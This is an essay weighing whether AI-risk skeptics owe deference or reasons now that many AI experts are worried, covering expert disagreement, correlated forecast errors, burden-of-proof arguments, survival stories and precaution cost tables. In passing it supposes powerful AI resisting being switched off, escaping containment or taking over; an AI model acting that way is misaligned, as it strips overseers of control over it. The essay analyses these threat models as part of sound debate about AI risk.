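A skeptic whose forecasts had all come true would still face an objection based on who now disagrees. For years some skeptics told the public to listen to AI experts instead of worried outsiders. Many of the experts are now worried too, so these skeptics seem to owe either agreement or an explanation. The argument has four steps:

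1. Skeptics told believers to defer to AI experts about the risk.
2. Many leading AI experts now take the risk seriously.
3. Anyone who tells others to defer to a group must defer to it too, or explain why not.
4. So the skeptics who demanded deference should now defer, or explain why they don't.

The conclusion is about the burden of proof in debate. It requires these skeptics to respond, either by explaining their skepticism well or by changing their minds.

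### Who demanded deference

Some skeptics had asked what experts thought well before 2023. A 2015 post on Marginal Revolution pointed out that Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates were not AI researchers, and asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. It quoted LeCun as saying that most people who wondered what would stop a superintelligent machine from removing its own safeguards "are not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of prestigious researchers who were worried, so both sides were already citing experts.

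Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, went further in 2016. He wrote that few of "the people who should really know" saw AI as a threat to humanity, citing a survey he had run. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, of which 7.5% expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey.

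Other skeptics never told anyone to defer to AI researchers. Ng gave technical reasons in 2015. Cegłowski wanted people to distrust the believers' manner, which is different from asking them to defer to researchers. The argument doesn't apply to these skeptics, or to someone who first heard about the risk last year, because they haven't contradicted themselves. They may owe reasons on other grounds.

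Even Etzioni could easily answer this argument. People with inconsistent commitments have to give one of them up, and the argument doesn't determine which. He could say that he was wrong to settle the matter by survey and that he still finds the believers' reasoning weak. That retraction would be embarrassing, but it would give him no reason to raise his estimate of the risk.

Believers in AI risk also have to be consistent about expert opinion. If they dismissed the experts' calm before 2023, they can't treat the experts' alarm as decisive now without saying what has changed. Yampolskiy wrote that scientists don't settle facts by vote, but in the same paper he cited open letters "signed by thousands of leading practitioners" as a sign of broad consensus and defined AI risk denial partly as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus.

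### Which experts, and what they agree on

The list of signatories makes the second step hard to deny, but nobody can defer to a group without knowing what it thinks, and AI researchers' estimates of the risk run from zero to well over 50%. They have disagreed as widely about timing. Slate Star Codex noted that in an earlier survey, several experts were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

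This disagreement means skeptics don't have to accept the believers' estimates, but it doesn't justify great confidence in the opposite view. Similarly, a patient whose ten doctors disagree about whether a lump is dangerous can't conclude that it is harmless.

It is also unclear who counts as an expert on AI risk. Yampolskiy complained that skeptics were the wrong experts, but the same complaint applies equally to Hinton and Bengio, who won their prizes for making neural networks work.

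In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the strong sense knows many true answers to a field's main questions and can work out new ones. An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what prominent people think of it. Nobody can yet show that they are a strong expert on whether superhuman machines would kill people, because nobody knows the answer. Some people have stronger expertise on parts of the question. People who train models know most about how fast models are improving, security engineers know whether a sandbox is likely to contain a model, and historians know how long governments take to react to a new danger. A skeptic who doubts only the claims about how governments will react has little reason to defer to a computer scientist.

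Gregory Lewis, who researches catastrophic biological risks and posts on the forum LessWrong as Thrasymachus, published a defence of deference to experts in 2017. He admits that choosing the right experts can be difficult. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that vastly more powerful bombs were coming, while the Manhattan Project physicists would have said they were. He also points out that most philosophers are atheists but most philosophers of religion are theists, perhaps because religious people are more likely to choose that specialty. AI safety researchers could resemble either the physicists, who knew something the other specialists didn't, or the philosophers of religion, many of whom may have held their views before they entered the field.

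### How much anyone should defer

Lewis holds a strong form of epistemic modesty. He thinks people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of another equally well-placed person. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their reasons, but Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would settle on 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, because neither has any reason to think the other is the one missing something.

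On this view, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% but thinks AI researchers can judge it at least as well should move close to their median answer of 5%, or their mean of 16%. A believer at 50% should come down to the same place, so the argument can't be used only against skeptics.

Lewis also asks people who explain expert opinion away as bias, "How are you better?" A skeptic who thinks fame has made the signers vain has to show that the skeptics are less vain. He proposes that people who believe they have an argument the experts missed test it by publishing it and seeing whether informed people change their minds. If few do, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed. LeCun and Russell put their best arguments to each other in 2019, and neither did well on this test.

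Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year. He thinks people should spend most of their effort on the question itself and much less on judging who is reliable. He describes modesty as a rule that people must place themselves in some broad class, such as those who think they reason well, and assume they are as fallible as its average member. By that rule, he argues, anyone who believes they are awake should allow about a 33% chance that they are asleep, since dreamers usually believe they are awake too. He also asked a defender of modesty why he didn't believe in God, as most people do. The man answered, "Just no." Yudkowsky replied that anyone who may say this about God is using his own judgement about when to defer, and that others may do the same.

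These objections work best against a rule that counts everyone equally. Lewis weighs people by their reliability and by how independently they formed their views, and ends up giving theism about a 10% chance. He accepts that modesty does badly whenever a maverick is right, but he thinks mavericks are wrong more often. A reader of his essay hoped people would not think Yudkowsky was criticizing only Lewis's strong version of modesty.

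Yudkowsky does defer to some people, including his colleague Anna Salamon. He once spent two months helping to write a careful lesson on sunk costs (money or effort that nobody can get back), although she had wanted to improvise one and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became reluctant to keep disagreeing with her once she had heard his reasons. He had the more impressive reputation at the time, so a rule of deferring to reputation would have favoured him. By his standard, Hinton's fame does not oblige LeCun to defer to him, but LeCun would have reason to if Hinton repeatedly proved right where LeCun had been sure he was wrong. This standard gives skeptics one of their best grounds for rejecting the third step, even though Yudkowsky is himself among the people most alarmed about AI.

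### Why a hundred signatures are not a hundred opinions

Lewis supports averaging with the example of people guessing how many sweets are in a jar. If their errors are unrelated, the average of ten guesses is typically about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. AI scientists' errors are probably related, because they read the same papers, talk to one another and have watched the same chatbots improve.

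Suppose that *n* experts make errors of the same typical size, and that *r* is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Statisticians measure the spread of errors by their variance. The variance of the error in the group's average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of one expert. For *m* experts with unrelated errors it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

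*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *n* equally accurate experts make errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Their average is less than twice as accurate as one expert's opinion, while the average of 100 independent experts would be ten times as accurate. Adding more experts can never raise the equivalent number above 1/*r*. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, credit the formula to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that the upper limits "tend to be remarkably low".

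| Experts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody can measure how closely AI scientists' errors about extinction match, because nobody knows the right answer. Experts in other fields agree closely. Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* who forecast the magazine's advertising page sales, and of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But these are correlations between forecasts, not between errors, and people who are all right also agree, so the figures can't be used directly in the formula. Errors are easier to study where the answers are known. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models acting as judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, with the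 last four adding only 0.22.

The formula describes how precise an average is, so it doesn't mean that 100 signers cast 3.3 votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example in which voters sometimes all copy one signal and otherwise decide alone. As the group grows, its majority keeps becoming more sensitive to the evidence, even after the effective number has stopped rising. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that averaging also can't remove a bias everyone shares. If people who have spent their lives studying intelligence overrate what it can do, adding a thousand more of their signatures won't correct the mistake.

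Skeptics' opinions aren't fully independent either. Many of the AI researchers *Popular Science* cited as unworried in 2015 had worked on similar systems, and if Krueger is right, most had hardly thought about the question. Nine of the 11 skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration were superforecasters, who tend to start from how often similar things have happened before. The best-known skeptics of 2026 may be more independent of one another, since LeCun argues from engineering, Marcus from how hard people are to kill, and Kapoor and Narayanan from how slowly institutions move. By the formula, ten people whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide more evidence than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.3, so a small but varied group could outweigh a long list. Some believers also reached their views separately. Russell reasoned from what happens when a machine has the wrong objective, and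 Krueger was worried years before ChatGPT.

Goldman offers a more precise test than counting how many experts agree. Suppose Hinton says the risk is serious, and a second researcher then agrees. The agreement is further evidence only if the second researcher is more likely to agree with Hinton when he is right than when he is wrong. A disciple who would sign anything Hinton signed adds no evidence, and neither does someone who agrees with him 40% of the time whether or not he is right. But if a researcher would agree 60% of the time when Hinton is right and 30% of the time when he is wrong, that researcher's agreement doubles the odds that Hinton is right.

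An expert's endorsement can add evidence if the expert reached the conclusion independently, or examined a colleague's reasons for flaws and found none. Bengio comes close to the second case. He had argued with Krueger on his laboratory's mailing list and remained unworried after reading a draft of Russell's book, so he was hardly following others uncritically when he changed his mind in 2023. However, progress in language models changed both his mind and Hinton's, so their conversions are weaker evidence than two independent ones would be.

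Deference makes the overlap worse. In another of Lewis's examples, Beatrice starts at 40%, moves to 60% out of respect for Adam's 80%, and reports only the new figure. Charlie, who also starts at 40%, averages his estimate with the two he has heard and arrives at 60%. If Beatrice had reported her original 40%, the average would have been 53%. Lewis therefore wants people to tell others the estimate they reached before deferring to anyone, and to use the adjusted figure for their own decisions. A skeptic who answered the consistency argument by publicly adopting the signers' estimate would hide information that everyone else needs.

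### Choosing between Hinton and LeCun

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts. Hinton and LeCun are a good test of these criteria because they shared the Turing Award.

| Kind of evidence | Hinton | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Capable machines may adopt subgoals that harm people | Progress is gradual, and engineers can contain what they build |
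| Agreement from other experts | Bengio, Russell and many other signers | Ng, and an unknown number who did not sign |
| Credentials | Turing Award, Nobel Prize | Turing Award |
| Interests | Left Google in 2023 | Runs a company building an alternative to language models |
| Track record | Wrong about the need for radiologists | Wrong about what language models could learn from text |

The men have similar credentials, and each has made a famous failed forecast. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get, because questions that only experts can answer today often become easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Forecasts of AI's abilities can now be checked this way. Forecasts of extinction are much harder to check, since nobody would be left to confirm that the believers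 were right. Believers' records deserve the same scrutiny. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident that AI would take off fast, because the arguments had significant gaps.

Money can influence sincere people. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI companies employ people who call the technology safe and people who call it dangerous, and both may own shares. Whole fields can be biased too. Goldman warns that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate their evidence to outsiders. AI safety researchers need the risk to be real to justify their funding, while people building more capable systems need it to be manageable.

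People are more credible when they speak against their own interests, because listeners can rule out self-interest as the explanation. Hinton left a job at Google so that he could talk freely, and he had to accept that his life's work might lead to disaster. But he was 75 and worked part-time, which made leaving easier, and his warnings have brought him a far larger audience. Executives who give the same warning and keep building AI have given up less than he did. His resignation is strong evidence that he means what he says, but weaker evidence that he is right, since people also resign over sincere mistakes.

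### What an expert dissenter owes

LeCun is one of the experts, so a rule that outsiders should listen to experts doesn't obviously bind him. Doctors can disagree with their colleagues and still think patients should listen to doctors. On Lewis's view, though, LeCun should raise his estimate of the risk in light of his colleagues' estimates, and they should lower theirs in light of his.

Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories but thinks policymakers should follow the consensus, because outsiders have no reason to prefer his opinion to a rival's. LeCun could likewise keep arguing in public that extinction is very unlikely, while telling ministers that equally qualified people disagree with him.

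He also owes a better reply to the question about safeguards, which he answered in 2015 by remarking on who was asking. Since 2023, Hinton and Bengio have been among those asking it. He has since given reasons that others can assess, such as his argument from gradual progress, and these do much more to meet his burden in debate than calling Amodei deluded. He could do still more by saying what would change his mind, as MIRI did in 2017.

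Laypeople need these answers because they often can't judge whether an expert's premises are true. Goldman notes that they can still see whether one expert keeps answering objections while the other leaves them unanswered. He treats this as fallible evidence of greater knowledge, since a well-coached debater can look better informed than a real authority. An expert who refuses to engage deprives the public of one of its few clues.

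A duty to answer an argument is different from a duty to accept it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* warns against requiring people to abandon any conclusion they can't prove to their opponent's satisfaction. Someone who doubts that the external world exists will reject every proof of it, but that is no reason to stop believing in tables. LeCun can therefore meet a duty to answer without convincing Bengio. He should change his mind only if his reasons turn out to be bad, or if the case against his view, including his peers' opinions, outweighs them.

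### When dissent helps and when it harms

The field may be better off if LeCun refuses to change his mind. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that people who silence a true opinion lose the chance to correct themselves, and that even a false opinion helps them see why their own view is right. In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related argument using a mathematical model of how scientists divide up their work.

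Suppose exactly one of two approaches to building safe AI will work, with a 70% chance that it is the first. Suppose also that two laboratories are enough to find out whether either approach works. If all ten laboratories in the field pursue the first approach, the field has a 70% chance of success. If two of them try the second instead, the field is certain to succeed. Kitcher pointed out that scientists who want personal credit may divide themselves between approaches in this useful way, because they get less credit for joining an approach that many others are already pursuing.

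This is a good reason for someone to fund LeCun's alternative to language models, but not to think he is right. In the example, the two laboratories do valuable work even if everyone in them agrees that their approach has only a 30% chance.

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, examine dissent that holds science back. They give as a possible example the research that cigarette makers funded to cast doubt on whether smoking causes lung cancer. They build on the idea of inductive risk, the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. In their view, climate skepticism goes wrong when it systematically puts avoiding risks to producers ahead of avoiding risks to the public. An oil company does this if it demands near-certainty before accepting a rule, since a false alarm would cost the company money while a missed warning would mostly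 hurt other people. *On epistemically detrimental dissent* disputes part of this account, arguing that a non-scientific agenda and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be detrimental, and that the core problem is skewed science combined with effective ways of spreading it to the public.

Yampolskiy compares AI companies to tobacco firms, but the comparison doesn't yet fit the best-known AI skeptics. Tobacco companies attacked a finding that had strong evidence behind it, while AI experts have not agreed on how large the risk is. The skeptics also mostly give interviews and have published few studies that anyone could have skewed. A company would resemble the tobacco firms much more closely if it hid tests that showed dangerous behaviour or paid for tests designed to find none, as would a safety group that exaggerated a laboratory result to raise money.

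### After hearing the argument

Believers in AI risk had a reply to appeals to expert opinion long before experts joined them. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a man called Arthur hears two equally surprising claims about rocks. He gives the one from a famous geologist a 90% chance of being true and the one from a fourteen-year-old delinquent a 10% chance. But if the speakers explain their reasons in full, Arthur can judge those reasons, and who is speaking matters much less.

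MIRI told Cegłowski that looking like a crank matters less once people have heard the crank's case. A skeptic who knows the case for AI risk well can now say the same about the standing of the people who signed the 2023 statement. The statement gives no reasons, so the skeptic learns from it only who else accepts an argument they have already weighed.

The reply fully works only for a listener who can check every step of the argument. Anyone can see why a robot with a single goal might resist being switched off. But whether the next models will form lasting goals of their own is partly a matter of judgement, and people who have trained many models may have good reasons they can't fully put into words. On such steps, Hinton's opinion should still count for something, even to a reader who knows the argument well, and so should LeCun's. Someone who has heard neither side has more reason than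 LeCun to be moved by the signatures.

Lewis describes students who think one introductory economics lecture has refuted the case for the minimum wage. Economists all know the lecture's argument and still disagree about the policy, so they have probably thought of something the students haven't. Skeptics who think an off switch settles the question of AI risk are in the students' position, and so are believers who think instrumental convergence settles it.

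## Whether the stakes put the burden on skeptics

Some believers in AI risk think skeptics owe a justification even if nobody can agree on which experts to trust. They argue that extinction would be so great a loss that people should take even a small chance of it seriously, much as drivers wear seat belts without expecting to crash.

### Price's low bar

Huw Price, the philosopher who criticised *Nature*'s editorial, makes this argument in *Big bang, low bar*. He starts from the risk-management rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas for the reasoning behind the rule. Douglas points out that we expect people judging a danger to consider the consequences of both raising a false alarm and missing a real threat. Two people with the same evidence should therefore act differently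 if their mistakes would have different consequences.

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023), an earlier version of the argument, uses two of her examples. Emergency departments run heart tests on many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home one patient with a life-threatening condition is far worse than testing several who are fine. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Price concludes that when one kind of error is worse than the other, the burdens of proof should be unequal too.

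His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Seals in its booster rockets had failed after a cold night. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned six months earlier of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous, and their managers at first agreed. Then NASA officials objected. One asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the company's managers gave way. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers put the chance at about one in 100. If the chance were one in 100,000, NASA could expect to lose one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches.

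Price wants a much stricter standard for risks to eight billion people than for risks to seven people. Airlines fly about 100,000 commercial flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. He therefore thinks the case for setting the risk aside must meet an "exceedingly high" bar, and he distrusts people who dismiss the risk, even if they are experts.

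Few skeptics give estimates low enough to meet Price's limit. Andrew Ng's estimate of about one in 10 million over a century just meets it. Among the 11 skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study, the lowest final estimate was ten times the limit, and the median, 0.12%, was 12,000 times the limit.

The benchmark is imprecise, though. A flight lasts a few hours, but Price doesn't say whether his one in 10 million applies to each AI system, each year or the whole future. If it applied to each year, people could accept a total risk of about one in 100,000 over a century.

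He also counts only the lives at stake if people ignore a real danger, whereas Douglas's principle compares that harm with what they would lose by acting on a false alarm. For *Challenger* that loss would have been small, because NASA could have waited for a warmer day. A false alarm about AI would do little harm if it led to more research, but a great deal if it led governments to ban useful technology for decades. Price's argument is therefore a much stronger case for investigating the risk than for stopping AI development.

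High stakes also don't make a danger more likely. A doctor can order a heart test while believing, correctly, that the patient almost certainly has indigestion. Similarly, a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can support research into it without having any reason to raise the estimate.

Price's better argument against extremely low estimates is that people making them should allow for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose Ng is 99% sure of the reasoning behind his figure of one in 10 million, and thinks the risk would be 1% if that reasoning failed. His overall estimate should then be about one in 10,000, which is a thousand times higher. To stay near his original figure, he can allow only about one chance in 100,000 that his reasoning is wrong. Few people are that reliable about anything complicated. The same would be true of a trivial question, so the extra burden in belief comes from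 claiming near-certainty and not from the stakes.

### Bengio's demand

A year after the extinction statement, Yoshua Bengio set skeptics a similar test in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), which asks for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make a superhuman machine behave as its developers intend. He adds that no existing institutions could stop a government or company from abusing such a machine.

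Bengio then responds to the reassurances he has heard. Some people told him that AI only predicts the next word, and he answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, however it does it. Others expected companies to build only well-behaved AI. In reply, he points to fossil fuel companies and to the drug companies that sold thalidomide, a medicine with horrible side effects. He argues that both found it profitable to ignore harm to other people. He thinks many of the reassurances are intuitions from people who feel certain but can't support them with convincing reasoning.

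Skeptics might fail his test even if they were right. Nobody in 2024 had a superhuman AI to examine, so nobody could have produced very strong evidence that one would be harmless. A listener can therefore infer little about the size of the risk from the skeptics' failure to produce that evidence.

The stakes can still matter to someone deciding whether to go ahead. An inspector who can't tell whether a bridge is sound may keep it closed without believing that it will fall. Bengio makes this kind of point by appealing to the precautionary principle, under which decision-makers should avoid a very serious and sufficiently likely harm even before they have proof. His test applies only to people who say there is nothing to worry about. LeCun, who says he isn't worried "at all", has to meet it, but a skeptic who thinks the risk is low and wants someone to keep checking does not.

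### Four ways to survive

People who believe AI could destroy humanity normally have to explain how, and listeners then find the explanation speculative. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask skeptics to explain how humanity will survive, which they say puts the burden of proof on the skeptics.

They begin with two premises about the next few thousand years: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. By "destroy" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they find two main ways each could be false.

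| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never gets as far as extremely powerful AI | Rapid progress, backed by a great deal of money and talent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Everyone has to agree, and anyone who cheats gains an advantage |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying people | AI and people may compete for resources and over who is in control |
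| Oversight | People reliably find and disable dangerous AI | Small chances of failure add up over thousands of years |

The table includes the arguments of many of the best-known skeptics. LeCun relies on something like oversight, since he expects engineers to contain what they build. Mitchell expects a superintelligence to care about human values, which is a form of alignment. The people who rely most on a ban, however, are believers in the risk, such as the signers of the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

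To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues imagine tossing up to four weighted coins. The first head saves humanity, and four tails destroy it. If *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* are the chances that the four stories succeed, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

(1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*)

They work through several sets of guesses.

| Type of person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
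|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Skeptics in the forecasting study used this same smoke-alarm arithmetic. Even so, giving every defence an even chance produces a risk above the AI researchers' median of 5%. The three philosophers also point out that a low estimate takes a lot of confidence. If there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, alignment and oversight together must have at least a 75% chance of working to keep the risk below 5%. They think each story has problems serious enough to make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable.

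The result depends heavily on how many ways to survive people think of, and someone who knows nothing can get either side's answer by changing the list. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) shows this by giving each way even odds of working. Grossi notes that some ways of overseeing AI need aligned AI to do the work, so they are no help once alignment has failed. Allowing for this raises the risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%, and a similar correction for bans raises it to 10.4%. Adding a fifth, unknown way to the original four instead lowers the risk to 3.1%, and adding four unknown ways lowers it to 0.39%, very close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

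The philosopher Leonard Dung recommends listing both ways to survive and ways to die, to get an upper and a lower limit on the risk. An incomplete list of ways to survive makes the estimate too high, while an incomplete list of ways to die makes it too low. He thinks one story deserves separate treatment, in which there are many superhuman machines but none can take over because the others would stop it. Marcus's argument that people are very hard to kill may also deserve separate treatment, at least as an argument against extinction.

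In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper limit, but doubt that the limit is much too high. They compare the method to listing the reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on the list. But people know these reasons from seeing many guests miss parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman machines, so nobody can tell how complete their list is.

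Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the step from conflict to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and want power, but they don't usually exterminate one another. A father wants money to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should keep pursuing more of it no matter what. Svarc says the three philosophers need a concrete mechanism by which conflicting goals would lead to the end of humanity, and suspects them of assuming that destruction is the default. They answer that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, while people may be unable to deter machines far stronger than they are. That reply is fair if the machines are vastly superior, but it is weaker against someone who expects AI and people to stay closer in strength.

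The time span also weakens the paper's challenge to skeptics. Skeptics in the forecasting study already expected far more danger over the next thousand years than by 2100, so they could accept most of what Cappelen and colleagues say about the next few millennia without changing their estimate for this century.

Dung is right that the paper leaves both sides with a burden of proof, so neither wins by default. Asking how humanity would survive is as reasonable as asking how it would die, and failing to answer either question doesn't prove the other side right. Asking skeptics how humanity would survive is still useful in debate because it makes them say which reasons they rely on. Someone who says that superhuman AI is impossible, that it would be kind and that engineers could switch it off has given three different reasons, and needs to say how much weight each one carries.

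### Pascal's mugging

Suppose an unarmed stranger says he will use magic to kill a trillion people unless you give him your wallet. You don't believe him, but if every tiny probability counts in proportion to the stakes, he can always name a number of victims large enough that you should pay. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it wise to believe in God.

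Price admits that his rule seems open to the same abuse, since anyone could block any project by describing a big enough disaster. He answers that in practice people must rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answer works for anyone who accepts those probabilities, but a skeptic who rejects them will still see the rule as being abused, and Price can only refer the skeptic back to the experts. The argument from stakes was supposed to work without an expert consensus, but it needs experts, or some other evidence, to show that the probability is large enough to matter.

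The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, objects to people who answer doubts about a dramatic claim by giving it a 1% chance and pointing to the stakes. He argues that anyone can invent dramatic claims. His example is a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless such claims compete and can't all be true, so most must have tiny probabilities, and a believer who gives one of them a 1% chance has to argue for that figure.

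Thorstad criticises, among others, the philosopher Richard Chappell, who holds that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high on average. Chappell replied that he was explaining how such averages work, and that endless carols are nowhere near as credible as the claims he had in mind. Chappell has a point, since the threat from AI is far more credible than the carols. But it is more credible because of reasons such as Russell's argument about wrong objectives and the huge sums companies are spending to build the machines, and Thorstad is right to ask for reasons of that kind.

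Chappell's *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* notes that it is often unclear whether philosophers who dismiss AI risk think it is negligible or think people should ignore it anyway. He argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time, and that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, which he says is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. In *The basic argument for AI safety*, a discussion of this argument, one reader replied that any given decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing superintelligence, so the burden of proof is on whoever says otherwise. Chappell answered that a decade of surprising progress is much likelier to produce it than an average one. The events of 2026 support him on that point. But his 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, and the chance that it destroys humanity is lower.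 If one in ten such machines would do so, the risk is 0.1%.

A risk of 0.1% is far too large to be a Pascal's mugging. Thorstad mentions several proposed thresholds below which people may ignore a risk. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and a recent defender of such thresholds about one in two quadrillion. The median skeptic's estimate in the forecasting study is well above all three. Ng's one in 10 million, which is also Price's benchmark, is below the first two, so on Condorcet's or Borel's view people could ignore some risks that Price wants them to take seriously.

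### Whether governments can use the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people may make such estimates, but don't want governments to restrict AI because of them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing sufficiently like extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

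A good track record doesn't help much either, because people who exaggerate rare dangers can still look like excellent forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event less than a 1% chance. They calculate that, with a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that she is worse than a perfect one.

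Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is about legitimacy. A government that limits people's freedom has to justify itself to them, and in a liberal democracy it shouldn't base those limits on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, people who want restrictions have to defend their risk estimates, and their opponents don't have to do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would be worth having even if the risk proved negligible.

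A reader of the essay suggested that if nobody can estimate the risk, it could be much higher than people think as well as much lower, so policies should also help if it is high. The reader had also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor call such forecasts far too unreliable to guide policy, then say that restricting AI is "likely to increase" the risk. They promise an argument for this claim in a later essay, but the claim is itself a forecast about the same subject. Price makes the related point that decision-makers often have only rough estimates, and that doing nothing is one of the choices they have to weigh.

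The reader's objection refutes the idea that an unreliable number should count as zero. It is weaker against the argument about legitimacy, because a government still needs reasons it can give to the people it restricts. But the legitimacy argument is incomplete, because a company that exposes everyone to a danger they never agreed to also affects their freedom, and a government that allows this owes them an explanation too.

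Governments can also act without settling on a single probability. A brief from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. That range is wide, but it rules out zero and certainty, and governments don't need to guess the hidden sides if their choice makes sense across the whole range.

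### When a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk, and that extinction would be a loss of *L*. If the chance of extinction is *p*, the precaution prevents an average loss of *p* × *f* × *L*. It is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / (*f* × *L*)

If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, the loss from extinction is $8 quadrillion. A precaution that costs $1.2 trillion and removes a tenth of the risk is then worth its cost if the risk is above 0.15%. If it removes only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1.5%. The forecasting study's skeptics, who put the risk at 0.12%, should narrowly reject the more effective precaution and firmly reject the less effective one.

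The same formula gives the most that each estimate would justify spending.

| Estimate | To remove a tenth of the risk | To remove a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Ng, 0.00001% | $80 million | $8 million |
| Skeptics in the forecasting study, 0.12% | $960 billion | $96 billion |
| AI researchers, 5% | $40 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Believers in the forecasting study, 20% | $160 trillion | $16 trillion |

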